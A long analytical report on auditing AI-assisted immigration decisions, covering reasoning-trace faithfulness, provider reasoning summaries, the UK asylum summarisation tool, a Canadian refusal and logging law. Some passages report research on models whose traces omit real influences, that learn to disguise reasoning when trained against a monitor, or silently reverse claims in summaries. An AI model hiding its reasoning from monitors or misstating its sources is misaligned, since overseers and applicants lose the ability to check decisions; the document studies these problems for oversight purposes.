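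The trace may be more informative about other parts of the file. If the rules require savings equal to nine months' rent and the applicant's money is spread over three accounts, the model has to add the balances and compare the total with the required amount. If the model concluded in its trace that the applicant had enough money but wrote in the draft that the applicant had too little, that would show that something else had influenced the draft. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a trace on questions like this than to one on the strength of the applicant's ties.

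The artificial hints also resemble material that real files can contain. Ferreira and colleagues compare them with leaked answers, hidden instructions and opinions stated by the user. An office might include an earlier refusal in the model's input, or a caseworker's note that the application looks weak. The refusal resembles the hint about the model's own earlier answer, which models credited least often in *Lie to Me*. The note resembles the hint about the professor, which they credited second least often.

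### Reading a single trace

The applicant cannot tell from average rates whether her trace is one of the faithful ones. The rates also come from hint experiments, which measure how often the trace mentions an influence that was real, whereas she needs to infer from the trace what influenced the decision.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer's letter changes the recommendation in 30 of 100 similar cases. The trace credits the letter in 21 of those 30 cases (70 per cent), and also in 28 of the 70 cases where it made no difference. So 49 traces credit the letter, and 21 of them (43 per cent) are right. Among the 51 traces that don't credit it, the letter still mattered in 9 (18 per cent). A mention makes it more likely that the letter mattered, but in this example most of the traces that credit the letter are wrong. The usual hint experiment measures only the 70 per cent figure,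 because step 3 discards every case in which the answer stayed the same.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to judge traces one by one in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Two specialists read more than 1,000 traces from four models and labelled about a third of them unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning skipped steps, left out inconvenient facts or seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. The researchers then compared 11 automatic methods with these labels. Language models that read the whole trace generally did best. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and reach 100 for a perfect match, ranged from 64.6 to 79.2 for traces by the two smaller models, but from 41.6 to 54.7 for traces by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

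The main weakness is the labels. The specialists could see only the text, so if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that nobody can recognise faithfulness by reading, the labels record which traces looked unfaithful. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is not observable and describe their signals as substitutes for it. Their method could flag a permit trace that contradicts itself, but not one that reads well and omits the real cause, such as the applicant's nationality.

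### Reasoning without readable text

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning without writing any words. After processing the prompt, such a model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, repeats this a few times, then writes an answer. This takes fewer steps, and therefore less computation, than a written trace, but the log contains nothing a person can read between the prompt and the answer.

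Ferreira and colleagues compared two models of this kind with one that writes its reasoning and one that answers directly. They tried to detect reliance on a hint in two main ways, by reading whatever text was available and by training a small program, called a probe, on the model's activations. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random hint-dependent case above a random independent one, so 0.5 is guessing. On mathematics problems from a set not used in training, the probes scored 0.85 to 0.91 for all four models. Losing the written trace therefore made reliance on a hint only slightly harder to detect on these problems, provided that someone could read the activations.

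On new everyday questions, the probe scored 0.76 for the model with a written trace, and 0.74 and 0.53 for the two models without one. A language model that read the written trace and answer scored 0.62. The researchers also tried to translate the wordless steps into text. This often recovered numbers from the calculation in mathematics, but mostly produced fragments for everyday questions. These results come from one very small model specially trained to follow hints, and larger systems may behave differently.

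Training can also make readable traces less useful. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training a model against a monitor, a program that checks its reasoning for unwanted behaviour, can teach it to disguise that reasoning. An immigration office that rents its model has no say in how the provider trains it to reason, and usually cannot access the activations that a probe would need.

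## What summaries of model reasoning leave out

An immigration office that rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through an API can't read the model's reasoning trace and receives at most a summary of it. The trace may contain the sentence "the employer's letter is undated and deserves little weight" while the summary contains only "assessed the applicant's ties to home".

### How a reasoning summary is made

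The model writes its trace and then the draft assessment. A summarising model condenses the trace. The provider sends the office the draft, with the summary if the office has asked for one, and either encrypts the trace or keeps it on its own servers.

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, the model that writes the summary is different from the one the customer chose. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, a second model, o3-mini, condenses the reasoning traces of a research tool in ChatGPT under its own instructions.

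Unlike the trace, Anthropic's summary can't affect the result, because the model that makes the recommendation never receives it. So editing the summary and rerunning the case wouldn't test anything.

On Claude Opus 4.6 and older models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest. If the model takes the 40 documents in order, document 1 may get a full sentence while document 31 falls in the less detailed part. Anthropic also sends the summary piece by piece. If the summariser starts before the trace is finished, it condenses early passages without the later passages that would show which early ones mattered.

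### What the office can store

The three providers offer somewhat different records. The table is based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's API guides as of November 2026, and Google's *Gemini thinking* as of June.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable trace | No | No | No |
| Summary | On request; the newest models may require the customer to verify its organisation | On request for newer models, by default for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older ones | On request |
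| Encrypted reasoning | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the response | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the trace | Separate count of reasoning tokens | Included in the billed output tokens | Separate count of reasoning tokens |

An office that keeps the default settings will usually log no reasoning text, and it can't turn on summaries for decisions it has already made.

Some earlier models gave customers fuller records. *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon Web Services, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary, so an office that upgraded lost the full text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that Google's Agent Studio console still displays the full thinking process, but the corresponding API does not. An official could copy the text by hand for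 one disputed case, but not for every case.

The encrypted reasoning lets the model continue a conversation, but the office can't read it. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the programmer Patrick McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He reports finding a 600-character signature and no text, and says Anthropic held the key. If a provider keeps no copy of its own, reading the reasoning requires both the office's encrypted text and the provider's key. Google's version may preserve less than Anthropic's, since Google calls it a representation of the model's reasoning state, while Anthropic calls its own an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.

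An outside auditor can do little with the encrypted copy either. OpenAI removes the reasoning if another organisation tries to reuse it, and the reasoning from several new Claude models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. On Anthropic's newest models, a request can also fail if someone changes an earlier message and keeps the reasoning that followed, so the auditor can't delete the letter from that message and see what the model would recommend with its original reasoning.

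The office might try to avoid these problems by telling the model to write its full reasoning into the draft, but Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests. The office can still ask for reasons, but the model would give them in its visible answer, which often omits influences that appear in the trace.

### Why providers withhold the trace

Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking while "preventing misuse", but it doesn't specify the misuse in its guide. OpenAI describes its limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as "safeguards against distillation", which means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities. When OpenAI released the first o1 models in 2024, it also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Google gives no reason in its guide.

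A better argument for withholding traces is that displaying them gives a developer a reason to train them to look respectable. This could teach a model to disguise its reasoning, as training against a monitor can. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites the view that a trace is valuable for oversight because training shaped it to help produce the answer, not to look a particular way. If every applicant could read the trace, a provider might train the model to leave out embarrassing remarks, such as a crude generalisation about an applicant's nationality, without stopping nationality from influencing the result.

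This is a reason not to display the trace routinely, but it doesn't justify withholding it from an auditor in a disputed case. The office has to answer for the refusal, yet it cannot hold the fullest written record of how its software arrived at the draft. *Beyond Training* says that someone checking a model's reasoning should be able to follow the causal chain from prompt to output. They can't do that with a summary that omits a step, and the office cannot find out which steps are missing.

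### How the losses multiply

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 documents across many permit cases really influenced a recommendation. The traces name 60 of them, and the summaries keep 70 per cent of those:

100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42

The summaries therefore leave out 58 real influences. Of these, 40 never appeared in the traces, and the summariser dropped the other 18. Someone who reads only the summaries can't tell the two groups apart.

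If there were also 100 documents that made no difference, and 30 of them appeared in the traces anyway, the summaries would keep the same 70 per cent, or 21.

| | Trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mattered and are named | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Documents that did not matter but are named | 30 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Share of named documents that mattered | 67% | 67% |
| Share of unnamed documents that mattered | 36% | 42% |

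In this example, an auditor starts by giving each document a 50 per cent chance of having affected the decision. If the summary omits the employer's letter, that chance falls only to 42 per cent, so the omission is very weak evidence that the model didn't use the letter. A mention raises the chance to 67 per cent, so about one in three mentioned documents would still have had no effect. Summarising weakens the evidence from omissions but not from mentions, because the summariser drops documents that affected the decision at the same rate as those that didn't.

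A real summariser may not keep the documents that mattered at the same rate as the rest. The traces in the example name 90 documents, so a summariser that keeps 70 per cent keeps 63. These could include all 60 documents that mattered, or as few as 33 of them. If the summariser tends to keep whatever fits the conclusion, the summary of a refusal will tend to lose evidence in the applicant's favour, such as the letter. An office therefore needs to know how much a summary keeps of the evidence that mattered, and can't multiply a general figure for how much summaries keep by a general figure for faithful traces.

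The number of influences that appear in the reasoning traces may also be falling. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If only 40 influences appeared in the traces and the summaries still kept 70 per cent of them, 28 would appear in the summaries.

### Comparing summaries with traces

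Providers can best measure what their summaries lose, because they can read both the full reasoning and the summary. But the tests in OpenAI's reports on its models mostly check whether the summary contains forbidden material. For o1, OpenAI trained the summariser not to produce disallowed content and tested it for this. The summariser for the later models o3 and o4-mini scored 0.95 on OpenAI's measure of avoiding content that breaks its policies.

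A summariser can do well on such a test by leaving things out. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but it could harm the applicant. If the trace contains an offensive remark about people of her nationality, a summariser trained this way may drop the sentence that would support a discrimination complaint.

There is little independent evidence of what summaries leave out. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found, in a small sample, that displayed summaries were much shorter than the hidden traces and sometimes missed their substance.

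Researchers can read the trace directly when a model is available for anyone to download. Young's approximate word search found mentions of the planted hints in 93.0 per cent of traces from GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, and in none of its visible answers. An answer is not a summary of the trace, but researchers could use the same set-up to test summaries by having a second model condense each trace and counting how many of the acknowledged hints the summaries still mention.

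A summary can also distort what it keeps. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) examined summaries of conversations in which the user's meaning was still unclear. It found that 62.5 per cent presented the unclear meaning as settled, and 5 per cent carried over a wrong interpretation. The rates for summaries of reasoning may be higher or lower. In the permit case, the first error would change "the letter may have been written for an earlier trip" to "the letter concerns an earlier trip", and the applicant would dispute a finding that the model never made.

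### What the summariser is told to keep

How much a summary leaves out depends partly on the summariser's instructions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked for a very concise summary of a trace, "highlighting key events and outcomes", in under 250 words, or a little over 300 tokens. In Young's experiments, the median trace ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another, so a summary at that limit would be about 40 per cent of the length of the shorter trace and less than a tenth of the longer.

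*MEMENTO* (2026), a method for shortening a model's own working notes, uses stricter instructions. The summariser must keep assumptions, constraints, intermediate results and important rejected attempts, and it may not invent facts or correct mistakes. The target is about a tenth of the original length, so these instructions don't require a long summary.

Suppose the permit trace shows that the system read the employer's offer to hold the job until 1 September, found no date on the letter, guessed that it was written for an earlier trip and gave it little weight. A summary of key events and outcomes might read, "Reviewed 40 documents, found no property or dependants at home, recommended refusal." A summary under the stricter instructions might read, "Document 31: job held until 1 September. No date seen, so assumed to concern an earlier trip. Little weight." An applicant who read the second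 summary could point out that the date is on the back of the page.

The ban on correcting mistakes matters just as much. If the trace adds up the applicant's three bank balances wrongly and the summariser supplies the right total, the summary will hide the error that led to the refusal. The instructions in *MEMENTO* were designed for a model's own use, so they may not produce complete records for an appeal. But they show that a provider could ask for a more useful summary without disclosing the trace.

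### Catching a misreading

A reasoning summary is most useful when it contains a claim someone can check against the case file. If it includes "the employer's offer lapsed in 2021", the official can open document 31, see that the year is 2027 and correct the draft before she signs. She can do this without knowing whether the summary is complete or whether the misread date affected the recommendation. Google likewise advises programmers to use summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts.

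METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* suggests treating a trace more as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning than as a narrative of its reasoning. A summary, like the trace, therefore deserves more weight as evidence about the savings total than about ties to home.

An auditor can also use a summary to choose what to test. If the auditor does 380 runs on the full input and another 380 with each document removed in turn, testing all 40 documents takes 15,580 runs. Testing only three documents that look suspicious from the summary takes 1,520. This is a sensible way to start, but finding no effect from those three would not show that the other 37 had none.

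### A better record

The office should first label the text accurately, for example as "Summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model; it may omit factors that affected the recommendation." That wording is clumsy, but a heading such as "The model's reasons" is misleading. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers who use traces as evidence should test and report whether the traces represent the model's decision process. Providers should also test their summaries and publish the share of influences named in the traces that also appear in the summaries.

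The log should also record why a summary is empty. The office may not have requested a summary, the model may have written too little reasoning to summarise, or the service may have failed to supply the summary. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, missing summaries were "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request included tools. The permit software uses a search tool, so this could have affected it. If the log includes the summary setting and the number of reasoning tokens, an auditor can at least tell whether the model wrote no reasoning or wrote reasoning that was not summarised.

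The log should also record the date and, where the provider discloses it, the summariser's version. Anthropic warned in an earlier guide, *Extended thinking*, that "summarization behavior is subject to change". If two refusals have different summaries, the cause may be a new summariser rather than a change in how the model treats employers' letters.

Sealed storage seems the best compromise for the trace itself. The office would keep the encrypted copy with the case, and its contract would require the provider to keep the key and decrypt the trace for an independent auditor if the applicant challenges the decision. The provider should also return a fingerprint of the unencrypted trace with each draft, so that the auditor can check that the text handed over years later is the original. *TRUST* (2025) proposes spreading such audits among several parties, so that nobody has to trust a single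 auditor and the provider can still protect its model.

An office that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can log the full trace without asking anyone. The model may be less capable, and the office would have to protect the personal details in the trace as carefully as those in the case file.

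## AI summaries of case files read by officials

An official sees a reasoning summary only after the model has made its recommendation, but she gets a case summary earlier and may read it before any of the evidence. The best-documented case-summary tool is the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), which became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026).

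### The asylum tool and its pilot

A person who claims asylum in the UK explains in a long interview why she fears persecution. The Home Office usually records and transcribes the interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The official who decides the claim may never have met her. The Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript for that official. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o and reports that the Home Office has refused to disclose the model's instructions, so outsiders can't tell what it is supposed to keep from the transcript. Claimants can obtain the transcript but do not receive the summary.

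The tool summarises only the interview. A doctor's report or an employer's letter would appear in the summary only if someone mentioned it in the interview.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot with two eight-week phases, the first in May and June 2024 and the second in September and October. The department chose two decision-making units because they were available. Sixty officials used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 in each phase worked without them.

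| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Officials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster per case (32%) | Officials' own logs of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without |
| 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete | Specialists read every summary before use |
| 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries | Apparently 6 of the 26 people who answered a survey |
| 42% thought the summary gave the right amount of information | The same survey |
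| The tool did not change the quality of decisions | Reviewers checked a sample of unstated size |
| Officials did not rely on the tool too much | 11 interviews |

The specialists withdrew the faulty 9 per cent of summaries before any official saw them, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The finding about quality therefore applies only to summaries that had passed an expert check. It doesn't cover what officials do with a faulty summary, which is what a claimant has most reason to worry about. If the pilot's error rate still holds in live use, a similar share of summaries are faulty and will reach officials unless somebody checks each one first. The rate may have fallen since 2024, but when an MP asked for error rates in April 2026, Norris gave the pilot's figures.

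The measure of quality, the share of decisions that reviewers upheld, is also open to question. That share was similar with and without the tool. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion the campaign group commissioned and published in March 2026, argues that the department should have measured how many of the material facts the summaries kept. That seems right, because a reviewer would notice a lost fact only by going back to the transcript, and the evaluation does not state whether reviewers did so.

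### Reading everything and still saving time

The MP asked how the department keeps faulty summaries away from officials. On 28 April 2026 Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether the official considered every supporting document. He mentioned no check on individual summaries before use. The day after the tool went live, the arrangements for evaluating it and collecting feedback were still being worked out.

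According to the legal opinion, it is hard to see how the tool saves time if officials have to go through the whole transcript to confirm that the summary is right. The lawyers suspect that officials rely on the summaries to a material extent, because otherwise there would be little point in having them.

A summary can still save officials time when they have to read the evidence themselves. The minister requires them to read the evidence, but not to check the summary against it line by line, which would take longer than working without a summary. Someone who already knows the outline of a story gets through fifty pages of questions and answers faster. Officials may also return to a case after days or weeks, and the summary can then save them a second reading, though it doesn't replace the first. Users in the pilot described it as a refresher that oriented them to the claim.

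The pilot's figures are consistent with this account. If the 23 minutes saved is 32 per cent of the usual time, officials spent about 72 minutes per case without the tool and 49 with it. At 240 words a minute and 300 words a page, an official could read about 39 pages in 49 minutes. That is enough time to read all of a 35-page transcript, but an official would have had to skim part of a 50-page one. The Home Office does not report how long the transcripts were or how much of each the officials read, and the officials reported their own times.

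According to Alsherif and Deen, officials do not have to check the summary against the transcript. An official could therefore obey the minister's rule and still copy an error from the summary into a refusal, for example by reading the transcript on Monday and writing the decision a week later with only the summary open.

The saving is also small compared with the cost of a mistake. The legal opinion cites a report in The Times that an asylum appeal costs about £4,000. Assuming an official's time costs £40 an hour, the 23 minutes saved per case are worth about £15, so one extra appeal in every 260 cases would cancel the saving.

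### Omission and invention

Suppose a claimant mentions on page 31 of the transcript that police came to her brother's house in March and asked where she was. If the summary omits this, the official may write that the authorities have shown no recent interest in her. An invented claim in the summary, such as that police arrested her in March, is often called a hallucination.

When an AI summary invents a fact, somebody can check it. If the summary mentions an arrest, the official can search the transcript for it, and the claimant can deny it if it appears in the refusal. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports a Canadian case in which a Federal Court judge found that an invented citation had undermined the decision. Anyone could look for the citation and fail to find it, whether software or a person had produced it.

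The official may confirm every statement in the summary and still not know that it omits the visit to the brother's house. To find the omission, the official has to read the transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to shorten. The claimant never sees the summary, so she can't correct it, and the refusal may contain only a general phrase about a lack of evidence.

Some users in the pilot complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. References would help officials catch invented statements quickly, because such a statement would either have no reference or cite a page that does not support it. They would not help officials notice omissions. The legal opinion suggests replacing the summary with an index, such as a list of the paragraphs in which the claimant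 describes torture. An index can also miss a paragraph, but an official using one reads the claimant's own words and may notice something important in nearby answers.

The Home Office's 9 per cent figure counts inaccurate and incomplete summaries together, so it doesn't show how common each fault was. The specialists may also have missed some omissions, for the same reason officials do.

Even a low rate of omission leaves many summaries incomplete. Suppose a transcript contains 20 facts that bear on the decision, and each has a 98 per cent chance of surviving in the summary, independently of the others. The chance that all of them survive is

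0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about a third of the summaries lack at least one material fact. About 27 per cent lack exactly one and 6 per cent lack two or more. For 95 per cent of summaries to be complete, each fact would need a survival rate of about 99.7 per cent.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that facts are lost independently. Losses probably cluster, for instance when a model neglects the middle of a long transcript. With the same average loss, clustering would leave more summaries complete, but the incomplete ones would lack more facts. The chance of losing a fact also depends on the kind of fact. A model is likely to keep something the claimant repeats ten times and may drop something she mentions once. The opinion cites research in which models struggled with what a story implies but doesn't state. If a claimant is ashamed to describe an assault directly, the summary could therefore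 omit her most important evidence.

The claimant is the best person to check the summary for omissions, because she knows what she said. The lawyers think fairness requires the Home Office to give her the summary, and they want her to be able to correct it before the decision. Many claimants would need a translation, but translating a short document costs little compared with an appeal.

### The job duties in a Canadian refusal

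Canada's immigration department, IRCC, also uses AI to write summaries for its officers, although its statements about this are hard to reconcile. In November 2024, it said that it used no "external" generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, in support of decisions (openparliament.ca, 2024). IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for its minister, states that the department does not allow generative AI tools in support of decisions, but also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies it uses. The note describes an internal chatbot, launched in early 2026, that helps staff with summarising and analysis. Alota's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle* reports that the department counts summaries for officers among its administrative uses of AI.

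These statements are consistent only if writing a summary for an officer does not count as supporting her decision. That is a poor distinction, because an officer who starts from a summary starts with the facts selected for it. Some of the summaries may be harmless, however. The note mentions annotations that collect basic information about a client so that officers have less to search for, but it doesn't make clear whether generative AI writes them.

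The refusal letter sent to the McMaster researcher, Kémy Adé, illustrates how hard it is to establish what such a tool did. The Toronto Star broke the story in March 2026, and *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset, quotes its report. The letter described her job as wiring and assembling control circuits, building robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), she had never done any of this work.

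The letter also included a disclaimer that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, but that an officer had verified all generated content and AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Star believed this was the first such disclosure in a Canadian immigration refusal. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) reports the department's reply that a human officer made the decision and generative AI played no role in it. The department reopened the file after the applicant's lawyer asked it to reconsider.

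The claim that AI invented the duties is an inference, although her lawyer and the Slashdot post treat it as fact. The disclaimer shows only that a generative tool was used somewhere in the processing. Moving2Canada (2026) notes that the department referred to a completely different occupation code from the one on her application. A clerk's error or a mix-up with another file could have attached the wrong duties to her case, and a model could then have summarised them accurately. An AI tool could also have picked the wrong code.

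Her lawyer said he would love to see what the officer saw. A decision log with the full model input and output would probably show where the mistake arose. If the robot panels are in the input, the mistake happened before the model ran. If they first appear in the output, the model introduced them. If they are in neither, the officer or a template probably supplied them.

Adé could spot this error because the letter contained something false about her. If a summary had left out half of her real duties, the letter might have said only that her experience was insufficient, and she would have had no obvious error to point to. Other applicants may not know that software handled their files. In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the lawyer Yameena Ansari told Jagannathan that the records available to applicants contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role.

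### Summaries that reverse the source

A summary can also misstate a fact that was in the model's input. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) reported that models often change a claim when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

The researchers built 940 pairs of documents, each about 264 words long and written like the findings of a large study. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim; one claim fit what models learn in training and the other conflicted with it. The researchers had 22 models and training versions summarise every document. Another language model counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate warning. All 22 were less faithful to the conflicting claims, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

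For an official, the kind of failure matters more than the size of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related subjects it usually failed by refusing to write a summary, which a reader would notice. It reversed the claim without saying so in only 1.3 per cent of cases. One version of Tulu-3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did so in 46.9 per cent. The rate was 6.2 per cent before direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suspect that the pairs marked faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse answers.

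The study included GPT-4o, the model that Alsherif and Deen identify in the Home Office tool. When the researchers told it to reason first, the most common failure was a reasoning trace that discussed the text's structure or style without mentioning that the summary would change the claim. Logging such a trace would not have exposed the change. Instructions designed to prevent such changes did not solve the problem, so the Home Office could not count on a better prompt to prevent them.

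An asylum transcript is quite different from these documents because it records what one person says happened to her, and a model may have learned nothing that conflicts with her account. On political, moral and other subjects without a settled answer, every model reported the claim faithfully in at least 86.6 per cent of cases when asked only for a summary. The risk of an unfaithful summary is probably greater where an account conflicts with general knowledge. If a claimant describes an injury that healed in a medically odd way, the official has to decide whether to believe her. A summary that corrected the detail without saying so would remove the evidence for that decision, whether it supported or undermined her account.

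### How far officials rely on summaries

The legal opinion cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. There is much less evidence about officials who read AI summaries. The Home Office examined the risk by interviewing officials, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so.

That is weak evidence, because an official who never learned of a missing fact could not report that its absence had affected her, and staff have an obvious reason to tell their employer they follow the rules. It is also hard to believe that the summary could not influence anyone when 77 per cent of survey respondents felt it helped them understand the case quickly.

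Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian lawyer, told Daily Hive that in one of his cases the reasons for a refusal had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, and he questioned whether anyone had reviewed it. The match is some evidence that no one had, but software might record both times when an officer presses one button at the end of a long review. The department replied that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal.

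Lawyer Nalini Reddy told Global News about a client who was refused a visitor visa because of her family ties in Canada. The client's partner is Canadian, but her children, other relatives and friends are all in the Philippines. Another lawyer, Andrew Koltun, won a court challenge for an Afghan refugee after an officer failed to look at all the evidence. The second decision copied the reasons from the first and repeated the error. An officer can make these mistakes without AI, so careless reading can't be blamed on summaries alone. These lawyers also mainly see cases that went wrong.

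The Home Office could learn more from an experiment. It could take closed cases, remove one decisive fact from some of the summaries, and ask officials to decide the cases again with the transcript available. The share of decisions that mention the fact would show how often officials find what a summary omits. For comparison, a second group would get complete summaries and a third would get none. The first phase of the department's pilot had 60 officials with the tool and 15 without it, so a small version of this test would have been feasible.

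For live cases, the Open Rights Group opinion recommends clear guidance that officials cannot rely on the summary alone, and software that makes them view the source material. It also recommends an audit trail of each step in the decision, to verify that the official did not disregard the transcript. As in the permit case, such a trail could show that the official did not have the transcript open long enough to read it, but it could not show that she read it.

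The audit trail would be more useful if it also kept the summary and the exact transcript the model received. An auditor could then compare both with the refusal. If the refusal repeats an error that appears in the summary and nowhere else in the file, the official very probably took the error from the summary.

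## Legal rules on logs, stated reasons and computer records

The law partly determines whether an office keeps the records that an audit needs. Some laws require AI systems to log what they do. Others require anyone who turns an applicant down to give the real reasons, and rules of evidence determine how far a court may trust computer records. The duties to log and to give reasons are separate, so an office can keep a complete log and still give the applicant a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

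### Events under the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems by purpose and includes software that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. If the immigration office were in an EU country, its assistant would almost certainly be high-risk. The maker of a tool that only summarises files might argue that the tool does only preparatory work, which can exempt a system.

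According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. activeMind.legal's *Article 12* reproduces the purposes these events must serve, which are to help identify situations in which the system may become a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

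Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which data matched and who verified the result. The log of a face search must therefore include the image that led to a match, but the Act does not expressly require the log of a permit assessment to include the model input.

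The applicant could argue that the general wording still covers the input, because software that silently drops her best evidence threatens her rights, and a log that omits this does little to help identify the risk. This is a good argument for logging search results and warnings about shortened text, but not for logging which evidence the system relied on, because the software can't observe that.

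*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for compliance when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. It proposes a minimum record of how the person and the system interacted, which could show whether the official opened document 31 before she signed. But Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify the people involved only for biometric identification, so a court might not read its logging duty as covering such a record.

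### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep the logs that are under its control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, which here is the immigration office. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

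Six months is short for a permit dispute. The log of a refusal signed on 14 May could be deleted by mid-November, before a court has looked at the case. An office that deleted its logs while applicants could still challenge the decisions would find it hard to defend that retention period as appropriate, but the applicant would already have lost the evidence.

The word "control" leaves another gap if the office rents its model, because the readable reasoning trace may exist only on the model company's servers. A company that supplies a general-purpose model is not automatically the provider of a high-risk system that someone else builds with it, so neither article clearly requires the company to keep the trace.

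These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July. They will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes migration among the fields affected. For AI systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Some older systems also have a grace period, and the original Act gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030. The Act's logging rules would therefore not have covered a refusal in May 2026.

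### Standards still in draft

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into instructions for engineers. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated the logging part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment. According to VDE, its subjects include choosing which events to record, monitoring after release and the information deployers need in the instructions for use. ISO's international standard describes common capabilities for logging events and is designed for use with a risk management system. Neither text was final as of 5 June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

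A company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. So if the final standard treats a list of retrieved passages as an event worth recording, most companies will probably record one. If it doesn't, few will. Both standards are about events, so a company could follow them closely without ever testing which document changed an output.

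### Canada's directive

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal government policy last updated in June 2025, binds federal departments. A department must tell people beforehand that an automated system will make all or part of a decision. Afterwards, it must give those affected a meaningful explanation of how and why it made the decision. It must also publish an assessment of the system's likely impact and keep that assessment up to date.

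The 2023 version of the directive also required departments to document the decisions of their automated systems to support monitoring and reporting. For all but the lowest-impact systems, the explanation of a refusal had to cover the system's role, its output and the principal factors behind the decision. Such an explanation is more useful to an applicant than a bare log of events. But a department can list the principal factors as the official understood them without testing whether those factors influenced the software.

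The duties also depend on whether the directive covers a tool. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions. It therefore matters that the immigration department views summaries for officers as an administrative use of AI. If a summary does not support a decision, the department may not have to mention it in the explanation. The duty to explain would then not cover summarizing, which is one of the easiest ways for a document to be left out of a case.

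### The factors actually considered or scored

US lenders must follow a much stricter rule about reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives people who are refused credit the right to a statement of the specific principal reasons. Its official commentary requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It isn't enough for a lender to tell an applicant that her score was too low. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

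The rule requires the stated reasons to be true and to be ones the lender actually used. If a lender's formula ignores how long an applicant has lived at her address, the lender may not give "length of residence" as a reason, even if she has lived there for only two months and the reason would sound convincing.

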